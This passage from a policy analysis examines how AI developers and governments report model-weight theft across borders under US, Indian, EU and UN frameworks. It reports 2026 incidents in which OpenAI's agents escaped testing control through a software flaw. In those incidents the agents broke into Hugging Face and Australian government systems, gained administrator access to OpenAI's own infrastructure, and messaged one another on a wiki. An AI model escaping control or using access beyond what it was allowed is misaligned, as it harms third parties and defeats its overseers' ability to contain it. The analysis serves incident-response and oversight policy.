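Arnold and Llerena argue that these laws wrongly make developers determine whether an incident involved deception and whether it raised the risk of catastrophe before they know whether to report it. Answering those questions often takes an investigation. And if only incidents with mass casualties are reportable, the government will usually have heard about them already. Arnold and Llerena would require developers to report model theft even if it causes no harm, and more generally to report events likely to change what governments believe about the risks.

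They are particularly concerned about models that developers use internally. These tend to be stronger than the models developers sell, and sometimes run with fewer safeguards. A law that mainly covers released products therefore misses the models governments know least about.

The best argument for narrow triggers is that broad ones would produce too many reports. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI told the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If every such event required an urgent report, a small state office could miss a serious one. Reporting also takes up the time of staff who should be containing the incident, and a company that must report whatever it finds has less reason to look hard for incidents. Confidentiality is also a concern,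 because a report that explains how someone stole a model would be valuable to other thieves.

Arnold and Llerena accept part of this. They suggest periodic reports for most incidents and urgent reports only for the most severe, starting with a bare notice where a full report would hinder the response. Companies could also anonymise and combine some reports. Arnold and Llerena would set minimum requirements for risk assessments to stop companies from avoiding unwelcome findings.

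None of the arguments for narrow triggers is very strong when applied to stolen weights. Confirmed thefts seem to be rare, so reports of them wouldn't overwhelm anyone, and a company can usually tell whether someone has copied a file without first settling what counts as deception. The concern about volume applies more to the European definition, which might cover any unauthorised access to weights, including an engineer opening the wrong folder. Such a case wouldn't justify notifying another government. A rule limited to copies that have probably left the developer's control would avoid most such reports and still cover thefts in which no one had yet used the model.

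Reports under the American laws can also contain too little to be of much use to a foreign government. Arnold and Llerena say the laws require little more than a date and a brief summary, and they want agencies to have powers to investigate and to set more detailed requirements.

California's law allows its Office of Emergency Services to pass the reports it receives to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The law does not list foreign governments, so they might not receive the reports. Some state laws also restrict the sharing of what companies disclose about their internal use of models. Arnold and Llerena find these restrictions hard to understand, because states often lack the expertise to act on national security risks themselves.

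### India's six-hour rule

India instead relies on its ordinary cyber incident rules. Since 2022, its national response team, CERT-In, has required companies to report many types of incidents within six hours of noticing them. These include data breaches, unauthorised access to systems and attacks on AI systems. The duty depends on what happened to the victim's systems, regardless of the attacker's tools, so attacks carried out with the help of AI need no separate category.

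Stolen weights fit this list easily, with no need to show an injury or an outage. But a developer will know very little after six hours, perhaps only that somebody moved a large file. Such a report could help CERT-In look for the same intruder but would contain little information about the danger from the model.

CERT-In's guidance extends the duty to foreign companies that serve users in India. In principle, an American developer might have to tell the Indian government about a theft in California soon after discovering it. The AI Act also applies to foreign developers. Both require the developer to notify a foreign authority directly, so that authority doesn't have to rely on the US government to share the news. But this works only for countries whose market a developer is unwilling to lose. A small country could adopt the same rule as India and still have no practical way to make OpenAI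 obey it.

### Who heard about the incidents of 2026

The incidents of 2026 are an imperfect test of these rules because in most of them, models broke into other people's systems rather than being stolen. The incidents do show whom companies chose to tell.

| Incident | Were weights taken? | Authorities publicly known to have received a report |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models and a German wiki, spring | No, nothing was stolen | AI Office, from OpenAI |
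| OpenAI models and Australian government sites, June | No sign of it | Services Australia, from OpenAI; then the Australian Signals Directorate, from Services Australia |
| OpenAI models and Hugging Face, July | No sign of it, though OpenAI's July statement doesn't address the point | AI Office, from OpenAI |
| Fireworks AI, October | Intruders reached customers' incomplete models | None |
| Anthropic, October | No, according to Anthropic | None |

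Hugging Face announced the intrusion into its systems on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI identified its own models as the source. Herbosch reports that OpenAI also told the AI Office. There appears to be no public record of either company reporting to a CSIRT. Hugging Face has an office in Paris, but France was one of the countries the Commission took to court that month for failing to transpose NIS2.

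The public learned from outside researchers that OpenAI's agents had spent two months on a dormant German-language wiki, where they wrote about 18,000 posts and passed messages to one another. OpenAI confirmed this on 5 September. TNW, citing Reuters, reports that the company's leaders had known for weeks. The Commission later confirmed that it had received an incident report but would not say when OpenAI sent it, so outsiders can't judge whether the company reported without undue delay.

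It is also unclear which deadline applied to the wiki. Nobody had shown any measurable harm, and TNW points out that the Code sets no obvious time limit for reporting strange model behaviour that has no concrete consequence. OpenAI reported it anyway. That is mildly encouraging for weight theft, which has an explicit deadline, but the report followed press coverage, or at least became known only after it. If only the developer knew about a theft, it would be under much less pressure to report it.

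The Australian case is the most useful for cross-border notification because it is the only one of the five in which a company is known to have told a government outside the EU. On 18 June, OpenAI's models gained access to four Australian government systems, including a site for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found this in mid-August while reviewing earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident. On 10 September, it sent a five-paragraph email to a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the site.

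According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), a blog post that draws on reporting by the Guardian and others, staff checked the inbox once a day and read the email on 11 September. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which leads the government's response to cyber incidents, on 15 September, and first contacted OpenAI for details on 22 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes emails and texts that show delays within the government.

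OpenAI knew what had happened for almost four weeks before it notified the Australian government, because it wanted to complete its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account. It later accepted that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner. The staged reports in NIS2 and the Code exist to prevent this kind of delay. Although Australia had a capable cyber agency, the notice then took five days to get from one part of the government to another. A published contact point for urgent AI incidents would have dealt with that second delay.

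In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and offered to help develop practical ways for developers and governments to disclose and respond to such incidents. Gibson's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026) also reports that the company admitted it had handled its response badly. These accounts do not describe the US government as sending the warning. Any agreement for states to notify one another would have to allow for companies that contact foreign agencies independently, perhaps before their own government knows.

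Fireworks AI is the only one of the five cases in which intruders are known to have reached stored models. An incomplete model is presumably one still in training, so this may well have been a weight breach. Greig reports that the second of the two October attacks started at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks's research machines, and that the intruders moved from there to the company's development systems a day later. Fireworks hired a security firm to investigate. Greig's account and the others mention the notices to customers but no report to any authority. Companies can report confidentially, so this is only weak evidence that Fireworks made no report.

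The breach at Anthropic the same month was less serious. Cathedral, a security startup, said its AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software, and Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion, as eSecurity Planet reported in October. Anthropic said the intruders had reached some customers' contact and account details but no weights, source code or conversations. Although other governments would be relying on the company's word alone, such a statement would be worth passing to them, because rumours of a stolen frontier model could alarm them as much as a real theft.

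### What California's lawsuit alleges

On 16 November 2026 California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion and similar incidents, alleging mainly that OpenAI developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. The suit would have been a natural place to enforce SB 53's reporting duty if that duty had applied. But the complaint's title page cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, and its introduction contains no allegation that OpenAI failed to report an incident.

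The allegation in the complaint that comes closest to a reporting claim is that OpenAI "thwarted" the state's investigation by refusing to give details of all the incidents it knew about. The attorney general opened a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). Smalley (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* that the state says it received mostly public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The state could still add a reporting claim, because California's unfair competition law also covers business practices that break other laws.

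OpenAI disputes the state's account. A spokesperson says the suit singles the company out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI has engaged constructively with the attorney general (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). In a statement that Smalley quotes, the company also says it "notified affected organizations" and published a technical report and a separate independent one.

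The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI's experimental agents also broke into the company's own infrastructure and obtained administrator-level access to critical systems. The state doesn't allege in the complaint's introduction that they copied any weights, but a model would need administrator access to reach its own files. The state seems to have learned of such incidents largely by investigating. Other states have relied on similar pressure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a joint demand for information about the July breach. A foreign government usually can't threaten a Californian company with a subpoena, as an attorney general can, so it depends much more on a duty to report.

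### What the AI Office can pass on

Even if a developer reports to the AI Office within the five-day deadline, Article 55 doesn't require the Office to send the report to the member states or to any response team. The article mentions national authorities only in requiring the developer to report to them "as appropriate" (the Code says "as applicable"). Neither phrase makes clear when a developer would have to tell, for example, the Polish authorities about a theft in California.

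The AI Office may share the report, however. Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, and the Code applies this to incident reports. These rules do not stop the Commission and member states from exchanging information or sending each other warnings, including across borders. The article also allows confidential information to be shared with regulators outside the EU under certain agreements. The AI Office could therefore lawfully warn all 27 governments about a stolen model on the day it received the report, but it could also decide not to, and it has no deadline for deciding.

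The national authorities under the AI Act are mostly product regulators, and a country's CSIRT is usually a separate body. It would receive a report made under the Act only if someone at the regulator or the AI Office thought to forward it. Even then, the CSIRT would have to ask the developer for indicators of compromise, unless the developer had also reported under NIS2.

Staffing may matter as much as the law. When the experts who led the drafting of the Code's security chapter delivered the final text in 2025, they wrote that the AI Office's staff were exceptional but few, and constantly busy with urgent deadlines. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They also urged the office to engage more with other jurisdictions, since it would receive information about frontier models that nobody else had, but the chapter contains no procedure for doing so.

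## How a report travels between EU member states

The AI Office may warn member states about a stolen model, but it doesn't have to. National cyber authorities, however, must inform other affected member states when a company reports a significant incident to them under NIS2. Whether this helps after a weight breach depends mainly on how "affected" is interpreted, because a stolen model can endanger all 27 countries without disrupting anything in any of them.

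### From one country's authorities to the next

Article 23(6) of the European Parliament and Council's *NIS 2 Directive* (2022) requires national authorities to inform other affected member states and ENISA of a significant incident without undue delay. This duty applies "where appropriate", and in particular where the incident concerns two or more member states. The authorities pass on the type of information that the company supplied, while protecting its security and commercial interests.

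A company has 24 hours to send its early warning, but the article sets no deadline in hours for the authorities to forward it. It also doesn't specify which authority must do so, since the CSIRT, the regulator or the single point of contact (a national office for liaison with other member states) can send the notice. That helps if one of them is overwhelmed, but each could also assume that another has already sent it.

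The quickest route is from one CSIRT to another. NIS2 requires CSIRTs to be available at all times and reachable in several ways, so a notice shouldn't wait for a daily inbox check, as OpenAI's email to Services Australia did. The more formal route is through the single points of contact, which forward the company's notification to their counterparts in the other affected states if the CSIRT or the regulator asks. The directive requires only that these offices have "adequate resources", which doesn't guarantee that they are staffed at night or on weekends.

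The forwarded notice will usually be only as informative as the company's report, which doesn't have to describe what the stolen model can do. A CSIRT could request that information in an intermediate report and forward it later, which seems better than delaying the first notice until the company answers.

Authorities can also inform the public, after consulting the company, if this would help prevent or deal with an incident or is otherwise in the public interest. A public statement would also reach countries outside the EU, such as Kenya and Japan, but the thief would learn from it that the developer had noticed. Authorities in other member states concerned have the same power under Article 23(7), so a country that forwards a report accepts some risk that a recipient will publish it.

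Every three months, each member state's single point of contact also sends ENISA a summary of the reports it has received. ENISA reports its findings to the member states every six months. The summaries come too late to serve as warnings, and they contain only anonymised, aggregated data. They could still show whether weight thefts were becoming more common if ENISA gave such thefts their own category. Anonymity would be hard to preserve, though, since a country might have only one or two developers whose weights were worth stealing.

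### Which states a theft affects

In the earlier example, a Californian developer has a subsidiary in Dublin and rents servers in Belgium. If the Irish authorities receive the report, they clearly should tell Belgium, because the intruder copied the weights from servers there. Customers in the other 25 countries noticed nothing.

On a narrow reading of Article 23(6), an incident affects a state only if it harms systems, services or people there, so Ireland needs to tell nobody else. On a broad reading, it also affects any state it exposes to serious danger, which includes every member state if the model is good at hacking.

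The directive's wording gives the narrow reading some support. Article 23(6) says only "affected", whereas under Article 23(3) an incident can be significant because it "has affected or is capable of affecting" other people, and Article 15 refers to CSIRTs "potentially affected" by an incident. The drafters evidently knew how to include possible harm.

But the early warning must indicate, where applicable, whether an incident "could have a cross-border impact". Asking companies about possible impacts would make little sense if authorities passed on only actual ones. The phrase "where appropriate" also allows notices in cases other than the directive's main example, an incident that concerns two or more states.

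The provision's history also supports the broad reading. Under the first NIS Directive, from 2016, authorities had to tell another state about an incident at an operator of essential services, such as a power company, if it significantly affected the continuity of essential services in that state. For digital service providers, the directive used wording close to today's Article 23(6) and did not mention continuity. NIS2 uses this broader wording for all the entities it covers, which suggests that a state can be affected without any of its services failing.

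On balance, the broad reading seems better, but a cautious official could follow the narrow reading without obviously breaking the law. So the duty to forward is least certain just after the theft, when a warning would be most useful. Once criminals have used the stolen copy to attack a Polish hospital, Poland is affected under either reading, but it will already have found out for itself.

NIS2 also deals with "cyber threats", which it calls significant if their technical characteristics suggest they could severely damage an organisation's systems or the users of its services. A powerful hacking model in the hands of criminals fits that description. National response teams exchange information about threats as well as incidents, even if no state has been affected yet. However, the directive doesn't oblige any authority to tell other states about a threat within a set time. The category also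 doesn't cover a model whose main danger is that it helps people make biological weapons, since that isn't a threat to anyone's computers.

### The response teams' network and the crisis network

The CSIRTs network brings together the member states' response teams and CERT-EU, which protects the EU's own institutions. ENISA provides the secretariat and the Commission attends as an observer. Members share information about incidents, near misses, threats and vulnerabilities, and help one another with incidents that cross borders.

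Article 15 gives the network one function that suits weight breaches better than Article 23(6) does. A CSIRT that is "potentially affected" by an incident can ask the network to exchange and discuss information about it, so Estonia could ask about a theft in Ireland without showing that it had suffered any harm. The function is most useful after a rumour or a press report, because a CSIRT would have no reason to ask about a theft that was still secret. When Hugging Face, which has an office in Paris, announced the intrusion into its systems in July 2026, any CSIRT in the network could have asked its French counterpart for details.

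The Commission is an observer in the network, so it could also connect the network to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. If the AI Office received a report of stolen weights, the Commission's observers could raise it with all the national CSIRTs at once. NIS2 contains no procedure for this, so it would depend on officials in different parts of the Commission talking to each other.

A second network, EU-CyCLONe, handles crises. Its members are the national authorities that manage major cyber incidents, and their work must be consistent with their country's general emergency arrangements. This matters for stolen weights because the people who need the warning may work outside cybersecurity. A CSIRT can tell a power company to block a server address, but it is less likely to know whom to call about a model that can help design a pathogen. A crisis authority should at least know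 how to reach the health ministry.

EU-CyCLONe concentrates on "large-scale" incidents, which NIS2 defines in two ways. The first is an incident that causes more disruption than a member state can handle, which a silent theft never does. The second is an incident with "a significant impact on at least two Member States". The second definition doesn't mention disruption, so a government could argue that it covers the theft of a very dangerous model, although the government would again have to treat danger as a form of impact. The network also has a general role in regular information exchange, so its members could discuss a theft that met neither definition.

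The later misuse of a stolen model might not reach the threshold either. A criminal group could use the model in a hundred moderately serious attacks across Europe instead of one huge one. EuRepoC, a research consortium that maintains a database of cyber incidents, found that individual operations against EU targets often stayed below the large-scale threshold but together put systemic strain on the countries concerned. It also found that the number of targets had risen while the number of operations had fallen slightly. If the attacks seemed unrelated, investigators might not realise that the same stolen model was behind them unless a warning had told them what to look for.

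The EU's 2025 blueprint for cyber crises is meant to make the different bodies work together. It is a non-binding recommendation by the Council, which represents the member states' governments. Under the blueprint, the CSIRTs network deals with technical matters, EU-CyCLONe coordinates operations, and ministers take the political decisions.

Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises* describes a 2026 exercise in which ENISA tested the blueprint. In the scenario, attackers compromised port logistics and navigation systems, stopped trains at borders, held transport authorities to ransom and exposed sensitive passenger information. The participants had to share information at all three levels. But almost all of the attacks were easy to notice because they disrupted services. An exercise about stolen weights would have to begin with one country knowing about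 the theft while every service in Europe ran normally, and the participants would have to decide whether the theft counted as a crisis.

### When national security overrides the duty

A government can sometimes lawfully decline to tell other member states about a theft that plainly affects them. The exception that lets companies withhold information to protect a member state's essential security or defence interests also covers the authorities that would otherwise forward the companies' reports.

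A government may also exempt particular organisations from reporting duties for their work in defence, national security or law enforcement. A European developer that trained a model for its country's armed forces might then have no duty to report the model's theft, so its government would have no report to forward. If national or EU rules make information confidential, authorities may exchange it only when this is necessary to apply the directive, and they may share only what is relevant and proportionate.

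Governments are probably more likely to use these exceptions after the theft of a frontier model than after an ordinary cyber incident. But the main exception lets them withhold some information and doesn't remove the whole duty to notify. A government that has to hide how it traced a thief could still tell other member states which model was stolen.

The exception's worst feature is that a government can use it without telling ENISA or anyone else that it is withholding a notice. NIS2 also sets no date for reconsidering the decision. Polish officials who hear nothing from France can't tell whether France is keeping a secret or has nothing to report. The EU's Court of Justice interprets security exceptions narrowly, but nobody can challenge the use of this one without knowing that a notice was withheld.

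National secrecy rules already hinder ordinary cooperation. The European Court of Auditors, which audits EU spending, found that national security laws were restricting what information could be shared (reported in Muncaster, 2026, *EU Auditors Warn Information-Sharing Gaps Are Hindering Cyber Incident*).

### One filing for many countries

The EU's newer reporting system, created by the Cyber Resilience Act, leaves much less to the discretion of the first country. The act covers the security of "products with digital elements", meaning software and devices that connect to other devices or networks. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report vulnerabilities in their products that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe incidents that affect a product's security. The first two reports are due within 24 and 72 hours, as under NIS2.

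According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page on reporting, the manufacturer files one report on a platform that ENISA runs and addresses it to the CSIRT of the country where the manufacturer has its main establishment. ENISA normally sees the report at the same time. The first CSIRT then shares it without delay with the CSIRTs of all other member states where the product is available. Each CSIRT also gives some of the information to the national authority that checks products on the market, according to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet*.

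This arrangement avoids the argument over what "affected" means, because the report goes to the member states where the manufacturer says it sells the product. Officials don't have to predict where harm will occur, and the manufacturer doesn't need to know whom to contact in all 27 states. If the same rule applied to an AI model on sale throughout the EU, every national CSIRT would receive a notice.

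Sending notices only to the member states where a product is sold would still miss some weight breaches. An unreleased model isn't sold anywhere, so the notice would have no recipients. Where a model is sold is also a poor guide to where a thief will use the copy. It would be simpler to send every notice to every member state unless the sender had a reason not to.

The Act probably applies to few weight thefts. A chatbot app for phones is a product with digital elements, but copying the model behind it doesn't obviously make the app less secure for its users. The platform is therefore more useful as a design to follow than as an existing channel for reporting such thefts. It is also very new. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* page lists an upgrade to version 1.3 on 4 November 2026, and there appear to be no public figures yet on how many reports manufacturers have filed or how quickly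 the CSIRTs passed them on.

### A delay rule for sensitive notices

If a report about a flaw that has no fix leaks, attackers can use it to exploit the flaw, and each extra recipient makes a leak more likely. The CSIRT that first receives a report may therefore delay passing it on in exceptional circumstances, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/881* (2026) defines.

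A CSIRT can delay sharing a report because of its content only if three conditions hold. The security risks of sharing must outweigh the benefits, handling restrictions must be unable to deal with those risks, and at least one of four specific grounds must apply. The regulation's examples of handling restrictions are the Traffic Light Protocol, whose labels tell recipients how far they may pass information on, and the Permissible Actions Protocol, which tells them what they may do with it. The CSIRT can also delay if it doubts that a particular recipient, or the platform itself, can keep the report confidential. The table shows how all six grounds would work if lawmakers applied them to stolen weights.

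| Ground for delay | When the delay ends | Applied to stolen weights |
|---|---|---|
| The manufacturer expects a fix within 72 hours | After 72 hours, if there is still no fix | No fix can recall a copy, but 72 hours may be enough to seize a server |
| The report contains enough detail to build an attack | When a fix or user guidance is available | Could last forever |
| The CSIRT can share part of the report, and that part is enough for others to protect themselves | When a fix or user guidance is available | The best fit, although the full report might never follow |
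| The CSIRT is mediating a confidential disclosure of the flaw | When the parties consent and delay is no longer strictly necessary | Rarely relevant |
| A hacked or poorly equipped CSIRT can't protect the report | When that CSIRT has dealt with the problem | Useful, but doesn't cover a state that wants the model for itself |
| An incident has compromised the platform | When ENISA confirms that it is secure again | Equally useful |

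The partial notice is the most valuable idea here. After a weight theft, other states mainly need to know which model is missing, what it can do and which traces the thief left. They rarely need to know exactly how the thief got in, and only one or two need the address of the server that holds the copy. A CSIRT could send those first three facts to every state within hours and the address only to the country where the server is. The Permissible Actions Protocol would also help, because the CSIRT could use a label to tell recipients not to probe the thief's servers, since probing might alert the thief.

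Most of the end dates are less suitable for stolen weights because they depend on an eventual fix, after which secrecy has no purpose. Stolen weights have no equivalent fix, so a rule for them would need a set time limit. Allowing three days to try to seize the copy, with one extension if the police could show progress, would be much safer than an open-ended delay "until the risk is mitigated".

The rule also doesn't cover two of the most likely reasons for holding back a report. The first is to protect an investigation. All the permitted grounds concern cybersecurity, so a government that wanted to protect an intelligence source would have to rely on national security instead, where it faces no such conditions. The second is distrust of the recipient's intentions. A CSIRT can hold back a report from a counterpart with outdated software or too few staff, but the regulation has no provision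 for a competent counterpart whose government might try to obtain the weights. Few member states would want to accuse another of that in writing. They could avoid doing so if a rule let the sender withhold the server's location from everyone who didn't need it.

The system's record of delays is the feature that most deserves copying. A CSIRT that decides to delay sharing a report must immediately tell ENISA, give its reasons, and say when it intends to share it. These delays don't restrict ENISA's access to the report. A separate exception lets a manufacturer limit what ENISA sees, but according to the ENISA guidance, it applies only to the 72-hour report on an exploited vulnerability. Even then, ENISA learns that a report exists, that the manufacturer has invoked security grounds, and, in general terms, which product is involved and the nature of the attack.

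Applied to weight breaches, this would let a government withhold nearly all the details, but it would have to disclose that it was withholding something. Other states would have less reason to worry when they heard nothing, and the government would have to explain its decision to someone early enough for the explanation to matter. The weakness is that the arrangement needs a trusted body to keep the record, which in the EU is ENISA. An agreement that included the United States or China would first have to find a body that all the parties were willing to inform.

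### The dispute over a single EU entry point

The Digital Omnibus, which the Commission proposed in November 2025, would create a single entry point, run by ENISA, that extends the idea of filing once to NIS2, the EU's data protection law and several sectoral laws. Member states are divided over the proposal, partly because they disagree about how much an EU body should know about incidents on their territory.

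*Digital Omnibus* (2026), the European Commission's February presentation to the member states, argues that the entry point would be a mere "tool/conduit" and would leave contacts between companies and national authorities unchanged. Countries could connect their existing reporting platforms to it. At a workshop with more than 150 national participants, ENISA had shown that it could build the system without storing the data centrally, which would avoid a single point of failure.

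ENISA would have 18 months to build the entry point after the law took effect, and the Commission could extend this to 24 if tests showed that it wasn't secure or reliable enough. The Commission estimated that the entry point would cost €6 million initially, plus €500,000 for each further law, and would need eight staff to run it. It estimated that a national platform covering only two or three laws would cost between €150,000 and €1.5 million, and potentially more if it were complex. For 27 countries, the total would be roughly €4 million to €40 million. This comparison somewhat favours the EU option, because several countries have already paid for their platforms.

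Three weeks later, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and Sweden rejected the plan in their *Non-Paper on Single Entry point for incident notifications* (2026), an informal discussion document. A company that reports an attack often needs help with it, and has usually built a trusting relationship with its national CSIRT over years. The six governments thought that moving reporting to the EU level would weaken that relationship and could slow the response. They added that most companies operate in one country or a few, so a European portal would complicate reporting for the majority without simplifying it for those that work across borders.

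They also feared that gathering reports from 27 countries in one place would create an attractive target, and that reporting everywhere would depend on a single system staying online. They proposed instead a website run by ENISA where companies could look up where and how to report, but which would not receive or store reports. They wanted the EU to align deadlines, templates and definitions first.

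The Commission's option of not storing data centrally would reduce much of the worry about creating an attractive target, but reporting would still depend on one system. The objection about trust is harder to judge. A portal needn't stop a company from phoning its CSIRT, and the six gave no figures on how many companies would stop doing so. The Commission also hadn't shown that the portal would make companies report more or sooner.

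Neither side said much about what happens after the first authority receives the report, though for a weight breach this matters more than the design of the form. Luxembourg's financial regulator was one of the few to raise it, in comments that appear in the Council of the EU's *Drafting suggestions on the Commission proposal on Cyber and data issues* (2026). It asked how other countries would get access to a report that the company had marked as cross-border if the data stayed in a national database. The website the six proposed would not solve this, because it would hold no reports.

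Another Luxembourg regulator, ILR, pointed out that the proposal leaves out the AI Act and suggested including it. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) made a similar request and wanted the Cyber Resilience Act's platform to be the entry point for all reports. Including the AI Act would improve the reporting of stolen weights, because a single report could reach both the AI Office and a CSIRT.

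The six countries have largely prevailed so far among the EU's governments. Together they represent far more than 35% of the EU's population, the share that a group of at least four countries needs to block a law in the Council. By June, a compromise text from the Council of the EU (2026) contained a new article on national entry points. On 21 October the member states agreed their negotiating position. According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the position replaces the single EU entry point with one in each country and includes an EU information point and provisions meant to make notification more uniform and cover cross-border cases.

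The European Parliament still has to agree on its position before negotiations can begin. In June, two of its committees published a joint draft that includes cybersecurity measures, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). As of early December 2026, there appears to be no final law. For now, the Cyber Resilience Act is the only one of these laws with a common EU platform that passes reports to other countries' CSIRTs.

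### How well member states have shared information

When the Commission evaluated the first NIS Directive in 2020, it found that member states did not systematically share information, which left them without a shared understanding of the threats they faced. Partly in response, NIS2 gave EU-CyCLONe a legal basis and set out the duties to forward and summarise reports.

The Court of Auditors found much the same weakness in September 2026. RTP's *Falhas na partilha de informação dificultam resposta da UE a ciberataques* (2026) reports that the court judged the EU's measures for detecting and responding to significant cyber incidents only "partially effective", because of failures in communicating data and delays in carrying out the measures. The audit also found that the framework for cooperation is advancing, according to a summary by the documentation centre CDE Universitat de València (2026).

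According to Muncaster, the auditors blamed the slow transposition of NIS2 and found that the CSIRTs and EU-CyCLONe lacked formally defined roles, which hampered their cooperation. This is a serious problem for weight breaches because it's already unclear whether a theft is a technical matter for the CSIRTs or a crisis for EU-CyCLONe. Without clear responsibilities, a country may send a report of stolen weights to the wrong network, or wait while officials work out which is right.

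Another system, the European Cybersecurity Alert System, is meant to link national and cross-border centres that detect threats. The auditors found that procurement delays had kept two of its hubs from starting operations, and that the system still lacked cooperation agreements, technical standards and a common way of classifying information. Without a shared classification, one country might label a weight theft as industrial espionage and another as a routine data leak. Software that sorts incoming alerts by category could then give the theft a low priority in both countries.

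The auditors also found that nobody was vetting the organisations that received EU cybersecurity funding. They warned that this exposed the organisations to influence from non-EU states and could let foreign authorities obtain sensitive security information. This risk strengthens the case for partial notices when weights are stolen, because a leaked report giving the location of a copy of a frontier model could lead to a second theft. A leaked list of server addresses, by comparison, loses its value within weeks as intruders move on.

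A notice about stolen or leaked AI weights would also have to stand out among many others. ENISA analysed 8,257 incidents from 2025, or about 23 a day, in its annual threat report, which Muncaster summarises. Of these, 51% were low-impact attacks that flood a website with traffic. Staff handling that volume need a quick way to recognise the rare report that concerns every country.

None of this evidence measures cross-border notification directly. There appears to be no public data on how many reports member states have forwarded under Article 23(6), how long they took, or what the recipients did with them. The audit is also an imperfect test of NIS2, since several countries had not fully transposed the directive, and stronger laws may need more time to work. But countries shared too little information under the previous directive and have continued to do so under NIS2. This suggests that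 a duty to forward reports won't produce prompt warnings unless somebody can see when a government fails to send one.

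## What UN norms ask states to tell one another about cyber incidents

EU countries have a duty to inform one another of significant cyber incidents, but not to inform countries outside the EU. The nearest global equivalent is a set of voluntary norms that governments have agreed at the United Nations, which cover countries including the United States, China, Kenya and Japan. Under these norms, the victim of a cyber attack should contact the country it came from. The norms don't cover warnings from a country that has lost something dangerous to the places where somebody might use it.

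### Who would tell whom

The norms come from paragraph 13 of the United Nations report *Group of Governmental Experts on Developments in the Field of Information* (2015). The General Assembly then called on all UN members to be guided by the report. Experts from 25 countries, including the United States, Russia, China, India, Japan and Kenya, later agreed on a commentary for each norm in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts on Advancing Responsible State Behaviour* (2021). A state that ignores a norm breaks the law only if its conduct also violates a binding rule.

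Eight of the 11 norms are relevant to what states might tell one another after a theft of weights. The other three concern human rights, attacks on critical infrastructure, and each state's protection of its own infrastructure. All eight norms in the table are voluntary.

| Norm | Who would tell whom | Does it cover a theft that damages no infrastructure? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Cooperate to make cyberspace more secure | Nobody in particular | Yes, but only in general terms |
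| (b) Consider all relevant information about an incident | The victim and the suspected state of origin consult each other | Yes |
| (c) Don't knowingly allow wrongful acts from your territory | The victim notifies the state the activity comes from | Only if the theft is an "internationally wrongful act" |
| (d) Cooperate against criminal and terrorist use | Police and other authorities exchange information | Yes, if the thief is a criminal |
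| (h) Respond to requests for help | A state whose critical infrastructure is under attack asks another state | Only if the developer counts as critical infrastructure |
| (i) Prevent the spread of malicious tools | Nobody in particular | Arguably, if the stolen model is good at hacking |
| (j) Encourage reporting of vulnerabilities | Whoever finds a flaw tells those who can fix it, and states share remedies | It covers the flaw the thief used, but not the loss of the model |
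| (k) Don't attack or misuse response teams | Nobody in particular | It protects the teams that would handle a notice |

The commentary on norm (c) contains the clearest expectation that states will notify one another. An affected state "should notify the State from which the activity is emanating", and the notified state should acknowledge receipt and help establish what happened. A nervous government would find it easier to reply because acknowledging a notice doesn't mean agreeing with it and being sent one doesn't imply blame.

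In the earlier example, an intruder working through Dutch servers copies an American model, and criminals later use it against banks in Kenya. Under norm (c), the United States would notify the Netherlands, but nothing in the norm or its commentary suggests telling Kenya. The Dutch would be expected to take reasonable steps to end the "ongoing activity", an expectation that is clearest while the files are still being transferred. Once the copy is complete, the Dutch could argue that the activity has stopped, although the Americans could answer that it continues for as long as somebody stores or runs the copy.

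The phrase "internationally wrongful act" narrows the norm further, because in law it means a state's breach of its international obligations. Strictly speaking, a gang stealing for profit doesn't commit one, and governments disagree about whether espionage is one. But the commentary also mentions non-state actors, so the experts probably had criminals in mind too.

*Due Diligence in Cyberspace* (2023), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), traces the norm to the principle of due diligence, under which a state must not knowingly let others use its territory to violate another state's rights. Whether that principle is binding in cyberspace is disputed, but in other settings it has produced a duty to warn. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships of a minefield in its waters. The case offers only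 a weak analogy for arguing that the United States must warn others about a stolen model, because Albania knew of a danger inside its own territory, whereas the stolen copy may be anywhere.

Norm (j) would help after some thefts. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's models escaped through an unknown flaw in software that fetched code packages. Under the norm, the US government should encourage people to report such a flaw to the software's maker and should share any fix, which would protect other developers who ran the same software. Sharing is easier because the government wouldn't have to reveal that anyone had stolen a model, but this also means a government could fully follow the norm while keeping the theft secret.

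Norm (k) addresses the fear that a government receiving a notice might want the model for itself. Under the norm, states should not use their response teams (CSIRTs) for malicious activity abroad. A CSIRT would violate it if the team learned from a notice where a copy was stored and helped its intelligence service fetch that copy. The commentary also says that a state helping another deal with an attack should not exploit the opportunity to harm that state or a third one. Neither provision includes a way to check compliance, so a cautious sender would still leave out the server's address.

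### Designating a developer as critical infrastructure

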